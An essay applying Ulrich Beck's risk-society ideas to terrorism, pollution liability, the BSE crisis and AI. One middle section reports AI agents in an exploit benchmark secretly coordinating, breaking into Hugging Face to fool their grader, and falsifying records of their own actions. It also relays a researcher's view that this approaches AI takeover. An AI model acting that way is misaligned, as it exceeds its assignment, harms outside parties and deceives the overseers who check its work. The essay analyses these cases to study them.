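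Beck revised his theory in a 2002 article, *The Terrorist Threat*. He argued that ecological and financial disasters happen by chance, as side effects, while terrorist attacks are intentional. He added that active mistrust replaces active trust because anyone might be an attacker, and that suspicion spreads to fellow citizens, foreigners and governments. In *Criminology and Terrorism* (2006), Mythen and Walklate used his theory to examine what was new about the "new terrorism" and criticized how law-and-order institutions depicted the threat.

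Beck repeated the point about intention in his 2006 lecture, but the suspicion he described there was of science, business and politics. He said they had gone "from trustee to suspect", because people now saw them as a source of risk as well as a means of managing it. Someone who distrusts a chemical company usually thinks it careless or greedy, whereas an airline passenger who distrusts the man in the next seat thinks he may want to kill her.

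Beck never quite fitted terrorism into his definitions. In a 2008 Seoul lecture, which shares the title *World at Risk* with his book, he described manufactured uncertainties as "unintended side effects of technological and economic development". That description leaves out terrorism, although the lecture discusses September 11 at length. The best defence of him is that a deliberate attack exploits a vulnerability that is itself a side effect. Nobody designed airliners as weapons, but a society that depends on air travel has thousands of large, fuel-laden aircraft for hijackers to "convert", as Beck put it in the lecture.

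### Guarding one of two sites

Suppose an accident will happen at one of two chemical plants, each equally likely, and will cause a loss of 100. The government can guard only one plant, and a guard prevents the loss completely. Whichever plant it guards, the accident has a half chance of happening at the other, so the expected loss is 50.

If the danger is an attacker who can see the guard, rather than an accident, he attacks the other plant and the loss is 100. The guard only changes which plant is attacked. If the government tosses a coin in secret to place the guard, the attacker can only guess. He guesses wrong half the time, so the expected loss returns to 50.

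Secrecy doesn't always bring the expected loss down to what it would be for an accident. Suppose a disaster at the larger plant would cause a loss of 300 instead of 100. Against an accident, the government should always guard the larger plant, and the expected loss is half of 100, or 50. An attacker who sees the guard there will strike the smaller plant, and the loss is 100. If the government chooses by secret lottery, it does best to guard the larger plant three times out of four. The expected loss is then 300 × ¼ from an attack on the larger plant and 100 × ¾ from an attack on the smaller one, which is 75 either way.

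| Expected loss | Both plants worth 100 | Plants worth 100 and 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Accident, guard in the best place | 50 | 50 |
| Attacker who sees the guard | 100 | 100 |
| Attacker facing the best secret lottery | 50 | 75 |

Real attackers fall somewhere between guessing at random and knowing which plant is guarded. If the plants are equal, the guard never moves, and the attacker has a 40 per cent chance of finding out where the guard is, the expected loss is 70.

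Past records also become a worse guide to risk. If the guard stood at one plant for ten years and every attack struck the other, the guarded plant would look safe in the statistics, and an official who trusted them might send the guard away. This is another reason insurers found the frequency of terrorist attacks so hard to estimate after 2001.

In the 2006 lecture, Beck gave a real example of attackers bypassing a defence. The United States was spending billions on missile defence, but the hijackers of 2001 needed no missiles. He said past experience encourages people to prepare for the wrong kind of risk, the one they believe they can calculate. He also quoted Ewald, who wrote that precaution requires people to imagine an "infinitely deceptive, malicious demon" at work in an innocent-looking enterprise. That demon is hypothetical when the danger is a side effect of fertilizer, but airport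 security has to guard against real people who intend to deceive and do harm.

But as the lottery shows, an adversary makes the calculation harder, not impossible. The calculation requires knowing the attacker's aims. If he would rather destroy a famous monument than an expensive factory, the losses in the table are the wrong numbers to use. Secrecy doesn't have to exclude the public either. Citizens can openly debate whether the guard should spend three nights in four at the larger plant, as long as the guard's location on any given night stays secret.

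### Negligence and cheating

Many disasters are neither attacks nor pure bad luck. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe 2019) reports that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

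Nobody at Uber wanted to kill anyone, so this is a side effect in Beck's division. Yet the engineers made a known danger worse. Calling a disaster an accident also doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Another reader placed negligent but unintended disasters between accident and misuse.

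For the person placing the safeguard, though, negligence works like an accident. A pedestrian bridge over the Arizona road would have saved lives there, and Uber would not have rerouted its cars to avoid it. Volkswagen, by contrast, fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The company wanted sales, and nobody there wished to harm people's lungs. But the danger still adapted to the precaution, so more tests of the same kind would have caught nothing.

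So Beck's division combines two separate questions, whether anyone wants the harm and whether the danger changes in response to defences. The answer to both is yes for terrorism and no for fertilizer, which is perhaps why he didn't notice the difference. Whether anyone wanted the harm matters most for blame, but the response to defences matters more for calculating the risk. The Volkswagen case shows that a danger can respond to defences even when nobody wants the harm.

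### Accident, misuse and structure

By the late 2010s, writers on AI had made a similar division between misuse and accidents. Misuse is when people use AI to do wrong, as with faked videos or explosive drones, and accidents are when a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this left out a great deal, because both ideas focus on the last step before the harm, the malicious user or the faulty machine. They proposed adding a "structural" perspective by also examining the incentives and pressures around the technology.

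Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave the example of the European railways in 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilize fully or not at all, and some historians think this helped cause the First World War, though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Similarly, if AI made it easier to find hidden missile submarines, a government that feared losing its deterrent might strike first in a crisis, without any AI system taking part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such cases to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

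Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural view of AI risk is close to Beck's thinking, though they don't mention him. He too was interested in harm from technology that works. The structural view also fits the Uber crash, which looks like an accident until one asks why the emergency braking was off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered accident, misuse and structure as perspectives to combine, since one event can involve a technical fault, a culpable person and bad incentives.

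None of the three categories quite describes a system that turns out differently from what its builders intended and then works around the people guarding it. Its origin would be accidental, but the usual remedy for accidents, more careful engineering, assumes that the machine will not react to the precautions. Its behavior would resemble misuse, but with no malicious user to deter or punish. In 2019 this problem was largely theoretical.

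### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that pursue a task on their own over many steps. Each agent had to get into a practice target through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

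For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of the nonprofit, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from the safety organization Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached some of its private data.

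According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could fool it, although most people assumed that they were stealing the answers. They had found a way to produce a correct answer for any task within hours, but they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the grader would also check whether they had obtained the answer in the permitted way. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the grader in 97, an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

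OpenAI had never turned on the check that the agents were trying to evade, so they could have submitted their answers and received full marks. The attacker in the example of the two plants avoids a guard he can see, but these agents did a great deal of work to get around a check that was not running, and they harmed another company in the process.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their assignment, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to join in because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it would be social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person to get access. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. The agents' deception overwhelmingly targeted automated checks and rarely people. About 7 per cent of the agents falsified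 something in the records of their own actions. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, though it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

### A new kind of agent, or the usual kind of side effect?

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, gave a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that went well beyond METR's report. She had expected a few agents that had broken out separately, but found large teams running projects that outlasted any single member, and agents that risked failing their own task to get information for the others. She wrote that, compared with the cheating developers had reported six months earlier, this felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thought that within another six months leading models would probably be able to keep a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, and that agents trying to deceive human investigators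 could cover their tracks much better than these had.

On this reading, Beck's theory has no category for an industrial by-product that plans. It covers side effects, which do not plan, and terrorists, who are people.

The other reading needs no new category. AI companies train models by rewarding success, and a model may learn to get the reward in ways its trainers never wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI already knew this problem well. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents behaved worst when they had a very large budget and a task that might be impossible. The test's creators think 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks may be impossible. The hardest 22 per cent accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. A reader of Cotra's post asked whether "rogue agency" was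 the right term for a system that was simply trying very hard to finish its task.

OpenAI's conduct fits Beck's picture of industry well. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, and acknowledges that existing safeguards failed. METR's chronology shows that by July 4 the agents' activity had already caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed a weakness and let the tests resume on July 7. By the next day agents were communicating again. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. On July 17, Forlini reports, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI found out three days later that its own agents were responsible.

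It is less certain that commercial haste explains all this. In the Uber investigation, engineers described the pressure they were under. The published accounts of the July incident show weak monitoring and a quick restart, but they don't explain why OpenAI accepted either. California has since sued the company and may be able to find out in court.

Human terms may also misdescribe the agents' behaviour. Cotra called their cooperation "peer altruism", but a researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained models to collaborate in some settings, which might explain it. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read more than a thousand very long records, and warned that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whatever agent it was reading about. The same model had supplied about 5 per cent of the agents involved. METR saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but was not confident of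 catching it if it had. Beck said that institutions for managing risk had become suspects, and METR likewise had to suspect the model it used to investigate.

Both readings can be partly right, because one is mainly about where the behaviour came from and the other about what it was like. A side effect can adapt to safeguards. Antibiotic resistance, for example, changes in response to medicine without anyone, bacteria included, intending it. But bacteria become resistant only after the drug has begun killing them, whereas the agents acted on a safeguard they had only read about. That ability to anticipate makes guarding against them resemble guarding against an attacker, whether or not words like "motive" are strictly correct.

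The agents were still very different from Beck's terrorists. Their goal was a passing grade, and the damage to Hugging Face was incidental. One held back from deleting or restarting the company's machines, citing the ethical risk. Volkswagen is a closer comparison, but people at Volkswagen had decided to cheat, whereas the cheating at OpenAI resulted from training that was supposed to prevent it.

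How much the side-effect reading can explain depends on how training produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The terms of METR's investigation excluded both questions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents and let outsiders study these questions in the most serious cases. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. If the cheating largely disappears when developers remove impossible tasks and stop rewarding it, the side-effect reading will have explained most of what happened. If similar agents also conspire on tasks they could complete honestly, better test design will not be enough, and developers will have to plan safeguards assuming that the agents are looking for ways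 round them.

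## Why is no one held responsible for some technological harms?

In December 1987 Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed a claim for damage that air pollution had done to a forest. The owner had sued the federal government and the state of Baden-Württemberg because he could not sue the polluters. Many power stations, factories and cars had contributed, and nobody could trace the damage to any one of them. The judges held that only parliament could decide to compensate losses of this kind.

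The following year, in *Gegengifte* ("Antidotes", translated in 1995 as *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk*), Beck called such outcomes organized irresponsibility. *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era* (Galantino, 2022) defines this as a system in which people and organizations together produce and distribute risks but avoid answering for them. Galantino notes that the American sociologist C. Wright Mills had used the phrase in 1951. Mills thought that people in earlier societies could see who held power over them, and so knew whom to fear or resist, while modern people face remote organizations and feel only a vague anxiety. Beck added an explanation of how ordinary legal and scientific rules produce organized irresponsibility.

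### A street full of diesel cars

Beck's *Politik in der Risikogesellschaft* (1991) divides environmental conflict into two stages. In the first, activists tried to persuade people that industry was destroying nature, and by the mid-1980s they had largely succeeded. In the second, people argued about who had caused the damage and who should pay. Here the movement stalled, because its alarming scientific findings could not show which firm owed what to whom. Beck blamed pollution limits that were too high or missing and a standard of proof that injured people could not meet, and he called the result legalized, normal poisoning.

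Air pollution in German cities shows how the law can leave no one responsible for a harm. Diesel engines emit nitrogen dioxide, which damages the lungs. Suppose a woman who lives on a busy road develops asthma and wants compensation. She would have to show that a particular driver or carmaker caused her illness, but tens of thousands of cars pass her home every day, and the exhaust from any one car makes almost no difference.

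Most of those cars may also be legal. For about a decade, European Union (EU) rules have limited new diesel cars to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in a laboratory test. Cars emitted far more on real roads, so regulators added a road test, but from 2017 they let new models emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. If 50,000 cars emitting that much drive past the woman's home each day, they release more than 8 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per kilometre of road, and none of them breaks the rule. The limit restrains each car's emissions, but it also lets each manufacturer defend itself by showing that its cars comply. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the allowance in court and won in 2018, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the rule did not affect the cities directly enough for them to sue.

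The woman would also struggle to prove that traffic made her ill. If 100 people in her district would have developed asthma anyway and traffic adds 20 cases, a careful study could show that traffic caused one case in six, but not which ones. A court that accepts a claim only if it is more likely true than false would reject all 120 claims, including the 20 that are true. If traffic instead added 120 cases, the court would accept all 220 claims, because traffic caused more than half of the cases, and the polluters would pay for 100 illnesses they had not caused. German judges normally demand much greater certainty than "more likely true than false".

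She could not easily find an authority to blame either. Her city has to plan for cleaner air but cannot set emission standards for cars. The agency that approved the cars applied European tests, and the officials who wrote those tests can reply that national governments are responsible for the air in their cities.

Here, though, the EU's top court did find somebody responsible. In June 2021 it ruled that Germany had violated the limits for nitrogen dioxide over several years, as Hetzner (2021) reported in *Germany failed to protect citizens from cancer-causing diesel air pollution*. The limits apply to the air, not to individual cars, so it did not matter whose exhaust had caused the excess. Limiting total pollution and making one government answerable for it avoids the difficulty that defeated the forest owner.

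The ruling did not compensate anyone who was ill. In December 2022, the same court held that the EU's air quality directives gave individuals no right to compensation from the state, in a case brought by a Paris resident who wanted €21 million for damage to his health. A newer directive, which governments must write into national law this month, creates such a right where authorities broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests, had to pay a great deal in Germany, but mostly to people who had bought the cars rather than people who had breathed the fumes.

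### Beck's remedies

Beck thought causes are always open to dispute, so better science would not solve the problem. He compared pollution with factory accidents. When a machine cut off a worker's arm, people could blame the worker for reaching into the wrong place, the engineer for the machine's design, or the employer for speeding up the work. Nineteenth-century societies never settled who was to blame and agreed only on who would pay, as in the French law of 1898.

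He wanted similar bargains over pollution. For example, hotels on the North Sea coast could claim damages from the chemical regions whose waste drove their guests away, and companies could negotiate compensation with the people who lived near them, as some had done in Japan. He also wanted to change who bears the burden of proof. He thought even small changes to liability law might achieve a lot because they would apply everywhere and for a long time.

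Germany's Environmental Liability Act, which took effect in January 1991, shows how hard it is to hold polluters responsible. If a plant was capable of causing the damage, a court presumes that it did. But the presumption does not apply if the operator complied with its permit, so following the permit still protects the polluter. Beck criticized a similar problem in the German law on genetic engineering, which made operators liable without fault but left the injured to prove the cause.

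Judges have sometimes gone further than legislators. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California heard the case of Judith Sindell, whose mother had taken DES, a drug for pregnant women that later caused cancer in some of their daughters. About 200 companies had made it, and Sindell could not say which of them had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market, and made each liable in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. This worked because the pills were identical. The same approach would be harder to apply to asthma and diesel exhaust, because diesel cars differ and asthma has many causes.

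Blaming a group can also be unfair to its members. *Die unsichtbare "Cupola"*, by the legal theorist Teubner, discusses Italian trials of the 1980s and 1990s in which lower courts gave mafiosi long sentences simply because they belonged to the body that was supposed to decide on all major crimes. A company held liable in proportion to its market share loses money, but a man convicted this way may go to prison for a murder he knew nothing about.

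### Corruption, many hands and normal accidents

Organized irresponsibility can occur without anyone breaking the law. Beck was interested in harm that companies cause openly and with a permit, which he argued amounted to a legalized violation of citizens' basic right to life and health. West Germany had barred political radicals from public jobs, and he joked that under a comparable rule for the environment, the state itself would be barred from public service. By contrast, in 2016 German prosecutors charged 14 employees of the mining company K+S, including its former and current chief executives, over suspected illegal disposal of waste water. According to Planet Ark's *German court throws out pollution case against K+S executives* (2016), the court in Meiningen refused to open a trial because too much time had passed and it doubted that prosecutors could gather enough evidence. If the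 suspicion was right, this was ordinary wrongdoing that went unpunished.

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands," in which outsiders may be unable to tell who is to blame for a decision because many officials contributed to it. An investigator with access to every memo could often find out, but organized irresponsibility can remain even after a complete investigation. Even if everyone knew exactly how much each car emitted, a woman with asthma would still have no claim, because every contribution was lawful and too small to count.

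Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) explains how disasters happen, whereas Beck explains why no one is held responsible for the harm afterwards. Perrow argued that in some complex systems, such as nuclear plants, small faults interact in ways that operators cannot foresee and spread before anyone can stop them. He called these accidents "normal" because the system's design makes them likely sooner or later. Technology can also cause harm without any accident, as diesel fumes do.

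Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply Perrow's work to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*, but they reject the popular idea that disasters come from unforeseeable interactions. In cases such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the space shuttle *Challenger*, they find that people knew about the hazards beforehand and did not act, for social, political and economic reasons. If they are right, there was often somebody to hold responsible, and an investigator would need to ask who knew and who could have acted, as well as which part failed.

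### Scapegoats and bankers

Galantino reassesses Beck's idea by asking how political responsibility has changed since the 1980s. She describes two opposite trends. In one, politicians present contested choices as technical. Italy's health minister, for example, said in February 2020 that scientists, not politicians, were deciding the measures against the coronavirus. In the other, politicians claim to solve everything by force of will, whatever the experts report. In the second case voters can see who decided, but the politician chooses which facts to judge the result by and blames someone else when it goes badly.

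Applying Beck's concept of organized irresponsibility to politicians who claim to solve everything stretches it a long way. A president who boasts of a decision gives voters someone to remove from office, whereas the woman with asthma has no one to hold responsible.

Galantino's best example is the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, central Italy. A court convicted seven members of an official commission on major risks, including seismologists and engineers, of manslaughter for their vague assessment of the danger. Italy's Supreme Court cleared six of them in 2015, and the seventh, a senior civil protection official, received a two-year sentence. Galantino finds it remarkable that local administrators were not held responsible, in court or in public debate, although they had not strengthened buildings or prepared people for an earthquake.

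The L'Aquila case exposes a weakness in Beck's theory. A follower of Beck can call a disaster organized irresponsibility if nobody goes to prison, and call the convicted person a scapegoat if somebody does. Galantino makes a similar complaint about the trial that followed a fatal accident in 2007 at the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin, where she thinks that convicting dangerous individuals left the organizational causes untouched. Both complaints may be right, but together they allow any verdict to confirm the theory. A fair test would have to establish who could have prevented the harm before looking at whom the court blamed. At L'Aquila this test supports Galantino, because nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but people could have reinforced the buildings.

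Beck extended the idea of organized irresponsibility to finance after the Asian crisis of the late 1990s, describing the global market as an institution so impersonal that it had "no responsibilities, even to itself". The sociologist Dean Curran developed this in a 2015 article, *Risk Illusion and Organized Irresponsibility in Contemporary Finance*. In Galantino's summary, no part of the market is strong enough to redirect the whole or control its risks, and nobody can blame any one part for the damage. Curran also connected this to class, because the people who profit while the danger builds up are often not the ones who lose when it arrives.

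The American mortgage boom before 2008 is a good example of organized irresponsibility. A broker earned a fee for arranging a loan, a bank bought the loan and sold it on in a bundle, a rating agency declared the bundle safe, and a pension fund relied on the rating. Each could say that checking the borrower was somebody else's job. This protected individuals better than it protected companies. Prosecutors later found that banks had misled the investors who bought the bundles, and in 2014 Bank of America agreed to pay $16.65 billion. Shareholders bore most of that cost, and hardly any senior bankers went to prison.

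### The maker, the deployer and the user

An AI system's mistake usually involves the company that built the model, the business that put it to use, and the person who used it. Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, imagines a job applicant rejected by an AI-assisted system. The recruiter blames the software's recommendation, the supplier refers to the statistical model, the engineers say they only designed it, and the managers say they followed procedure. Heilbrunn's main point is that good records do not solve this, because a company may be able to reconstruct every step of a decision and still have no one who can justify it and accept the consequences.

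Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, attributes part of the problem to the technology itself. People use AI because it can find solutions they did not foresee, and for the same reason it may do things its makers did not intend. But courts have been less helpless than Heilbrunn's example suggests. After applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software, Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she allowed other applicants over forty to join it.

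When Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about a refund, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. Since January 2026, a California law has barred a similar defense, so companies that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that it did not cause the harm or that they could not have foreseen it.

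The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in Arizona is a clearer example of what Beck called organized irresponsibility. Uber quickly settled with members of the victim's family. Prosecutors then decided they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but she was the only safeguard left because Uber's engineers had switched off a better one, the car's emergency braking.

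Kroll and colleagues argue that much AI safety work shifts responsibility towards front-line developers and users. They note that American carmakers once blamed reckless drivers for road deaths, until Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) drew attention to the design of the cars. OpenAI has used a comparable defence. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT sued the company. In its reply that November, OpenAI attributed the death partly to the boy's "misuse" of the product, which its terms of use prohibited. In January 2026 another chatbot company, Character.AI, and its partner Google agreed to settle similar suits by several families.

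AI agents also seem to pass responsibility to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that agents working in groups checked less than single agents and more often ignored or deflected problems. Group discussion did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did. This is only an analogy to human organizations, since an agent cannot pay damages or lose its job.

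### What the law now provides

The EU has made it easier to sue over injuries that AI causes. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect or its causal link to the injury would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that it is likely. The court must then presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This addresses Beck's complaint that strict demands for proof of causation let those who create risks escape responsibility.

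The directive has gaps that Beck would have recognized. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination, so it would not help Heilbrunn's rejected applicant. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025 because governments could not agree. In most countries, manufacturers can also escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so people harmed by a danger as unsuspected as that of CFCs once was would bear the loss themselves.

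Congress has passed no general law on AI liability, so Americans rely mostly on state law about negligence and defective products, which judges apply case by case. When a company settles, victims may get money sooner, but judges may never decide difficult questions such as what the developer should have done.

### When AI harm has an address

In November 2026 the state of California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had built the agents, launched them and set their task, so there was no other business or user to blame. The harder questions are what precautions OpenAI owed to others and whether it neglected them, and much of the evidence is in the company's records.

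AI harm is often easier to trace than air pollution because a few companies make the models on which thousands of businesses rely. Insurers fear this concentration, but it means that victims can trace their claims to the same company. Anthropic's copyright settlement was possible partly because the company had downloaded identifiable books from pirate libraries, so the copyright owners could come forward. If authors instead lose income because many companies' models together flood the market with cheap text, they will find it much harder to show which companies owe them money and how much.

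The thesis therefore holds best for AI harms that resemble the diesel fumes, in which many systems each add a little and nobody breaks a rule. It may also hold where victims cannot reach the maker. Suppose a criminal clones a man's voice with a free model that a stranger has modified and reposted, then uses it to persuade the man's mother to send money. She probably cannot find the criminal, and the EU directive exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The thesis fails where one company controls the system and identifiable people can show what it did to them. It also failed in Beck's own factory example, once the law had settled who would pay.

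Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, thinks the institutions that are supposed to make AI safe are part of the problem. He gave a lecture on this in 2024, *The organised irresponsibility of artificial intelligence*. In an abstract from the same year, *Global risks and the organised irresponsibility of artificial intelligence*, he argued that people are defining the risks of AI, and responsibility for them, in ways that serve a "technoscientific elite". He thinks organizations in Britain and elsewhere presume to know what worries the public and to deal with it. He also objected that new research on AI "safety" and "alignment" takes for granted a particular view of where the technology is heading.

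Lechterman's chapter helps make this criticism precise with the example of the World Bank, which is closely accountable to the governments that authorize it but hardly at all to the people its projects affect. An AI company could similarly satisfy every expert evaluator and still owe no explanation to the people whose jobs, data or safety are at stake. Evaluators mostly examine whether a model is dangerous and do not usually ask whether the public wants a company to build it.

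But the members of a self-appointed elite can still be identified and questioned. If a government institute approves a model that then causes a disaster, people will know which institute to question. Safety researchers also produce evidence that others can use against companies. METR's report on the July attack named OpenAI and described what its agents had done, and a court can put such findings to the company. The report does support Stilgoe on a narrower point, because the agreed terms excluded how training had produced the behaviour, which is where the company's own decisions mattered most.

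## Who decides what counts as a risk?

Before the investigators examined any records, the terms METR had agreed with OpenAI already limited what the public could learn about the July attack. Beck's "relations of definition" are the rules and powers that determine who may declare something a risk, what counts as proof, and who must supply it.

Beck modelled the phrase "relations of definition" on Marx's "relations of production". Marx argued that factory owners could profit from other people's labour because they owned the machines, and that workers, who owned none, had to accept the owners' terms. In Seoul in 2008, Beck said that relations of definition matter in the same way in a risk society, and that both are relations of domination. A chemical company that employs its own toxicologists has a similar advantage over people downstream, who cannot detect the chemical and must prove harm by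 a standard they did not choose. In his 2006 lecture, Beck called the defining of risk a power game in which strong players shift danger onto others.

The comparison is loose, because nobody owns law and science as a company owns its machines. Beck made the idea more usable by breaking it into four groups of questions:

- Who determines how dangerous a product is, and who is responsible for it: the people who make it, those who profit, or those it might harm?
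- What do people know and not know about the causes, and who may demand information from whom?
- What counts as proof when every finding is disputed and a matter of probability?
- Who decides on compensation and precautions, and do the people most affected have a say?

### British beef, 1989 to 1996

The BSE crisis is a good test of these questions because an official inquiry led by a senior judge, Lord Phillips, spent almost three years reconstructing who had known what. Government vets identified the disease in late 1986. The inquiry found that the Ministry of Agriculture restricted what the vets could tell others for the first half of 1987. The ministry was responsible for both the prosperity of farming and much of food safety. In 1988 the government asked four scientists, led by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, to advise on the danger to people. None of the four had active research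 experience with this family of diseases, according to The Scientist's *BSE inquiry out in the open*.

Southwood's group reported in February 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the implications would be "extremely serious" if they were wrong. Hansard (1989), the record of Parliament, shows that a week after ministers received the report, and before it was published, a junior minister told the Commons that there was no evidence the disease could pass to humans. On the day of publication, Baroness Trumpington summarized the findings for the Lords. In her answer, also in Hansard, the "extremely serious" implications became "serious", and a risk that "appears remote" became "very remote" a few paragraphs later.

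The statement that there was no evidence was true but meant little, because diseases of this kind take years to produce symptoms and farmers had only been seeing sick cattle since the mid-1980s. Even if infected beef was dangerous, hardly anyone would have fallen ill by 1989. An official who thought there was a 5 per cent chance that people could catch BSE had almost no reason to lower that estimate, since the absence of human cases was almost certain either way.

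Ministers also pointed out that people had lived alongside scrapie, a similar disease in sheep, for more than 200 years without catching it. This was a better argument, but it assumed that BSE would behave like scrapie. The inquiry later concluded that BSE probably did not come from scrapie.

Beck contrasted a rule that treats a product as safe until somebody proves it dangerous with one that treats nothing as safe until somebody proves it harmless. British ministers mostly followed the first rule. The Scientist reports that they reacted to scientific fact and not to suspicion, so they ignored early warnings that nobody could yet substantiate.

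The public also wasn't told about some of the experts' doubts. In February 1989 Trumpington told the Lords that the government's advisers on medicines thought the risk was remote from products made with cattle material. That July, Southwood wrote privately to another expert that he was anxious about injections of serum from British cattle and thought the risk "moderately high". The letter became public nine years later, at the inquiry (*Government adviser saw BSE risk to humans in 1989*, Farmers Weekly, 1998). Manufacturers used such serum in vaccines and other medicines until 1991.

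The government sometimes went further than its advisers. Southwood's group had recommended keeping cattle offal, such as brain and spinal cord, out of baby food. In November 1989 ministers banned it from all human food, which probably saved many lives. But they described the danger as negligible and the ban as extra caution, and the inquiry found that this weakened the ban. Slaughterhouse workers and inspectors had little reason to apply it carefully, and in 1995 officials were still finding pieces of spinal cord on carcasses that had passed inspection.

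In May 1990, after a cat had died of a disease similar to BSE, the agriculture minister John Gummer offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. Beck mocked this kind of gesture in his 2006 lecture. The gesture also weakens his comparison with Marx, because Gummer's family ate beef like everyone else, while factory owners seldom risked injury from their own machines.

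On 20 March 1996, the health secretary told the Commons that ten unusually young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban. The European Union banned exports of British beef a week later. After seven years of asking for proof, the government had accepted a probable explanation based on ten patients, before strong laboratory evidence for the link came in 1997.

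Farmers received compensation much sooner than human victims. From August 1988 the government paid farmers half the value of a cow that proved to have BSE, and from February 1990 it paid the full value. It did not set up a fund for people who had caught the human form of the disease, and for their families, until 2001.

The inquiry's verdict supports only part of Beck's theory. Phillips and his colleagues concluded that the government had not lied and that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers. Ministers believed the risk was remote and feared an irrational scare, so they tried to reassure people, which the inquiry called a mistake. Those with the power to define a risk can therefore do harm without deceit or greed. Officials asked whether there was evidence of danger when there could not yet have been any, and nobody outside government could make them ask a different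 question.

### Danger thresholds for AI

The leading AI companies publish policies on which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one threshold is whether a model could meaningfully help a person with basic training to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI chose this threshold and decides whether a model has reached it. When it revised the framework in April 2025, the company stopped tracking persuasion under it and allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

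Companies do not always use this power to play danger down. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help somebody make such weapons. OpenAI did much the same with its ChatGPT agent in July. Unlike British ministers in 1989, both companies treated the lack of proof as a reason for caution. But no outsider required them to do this, and they could change the rule again.

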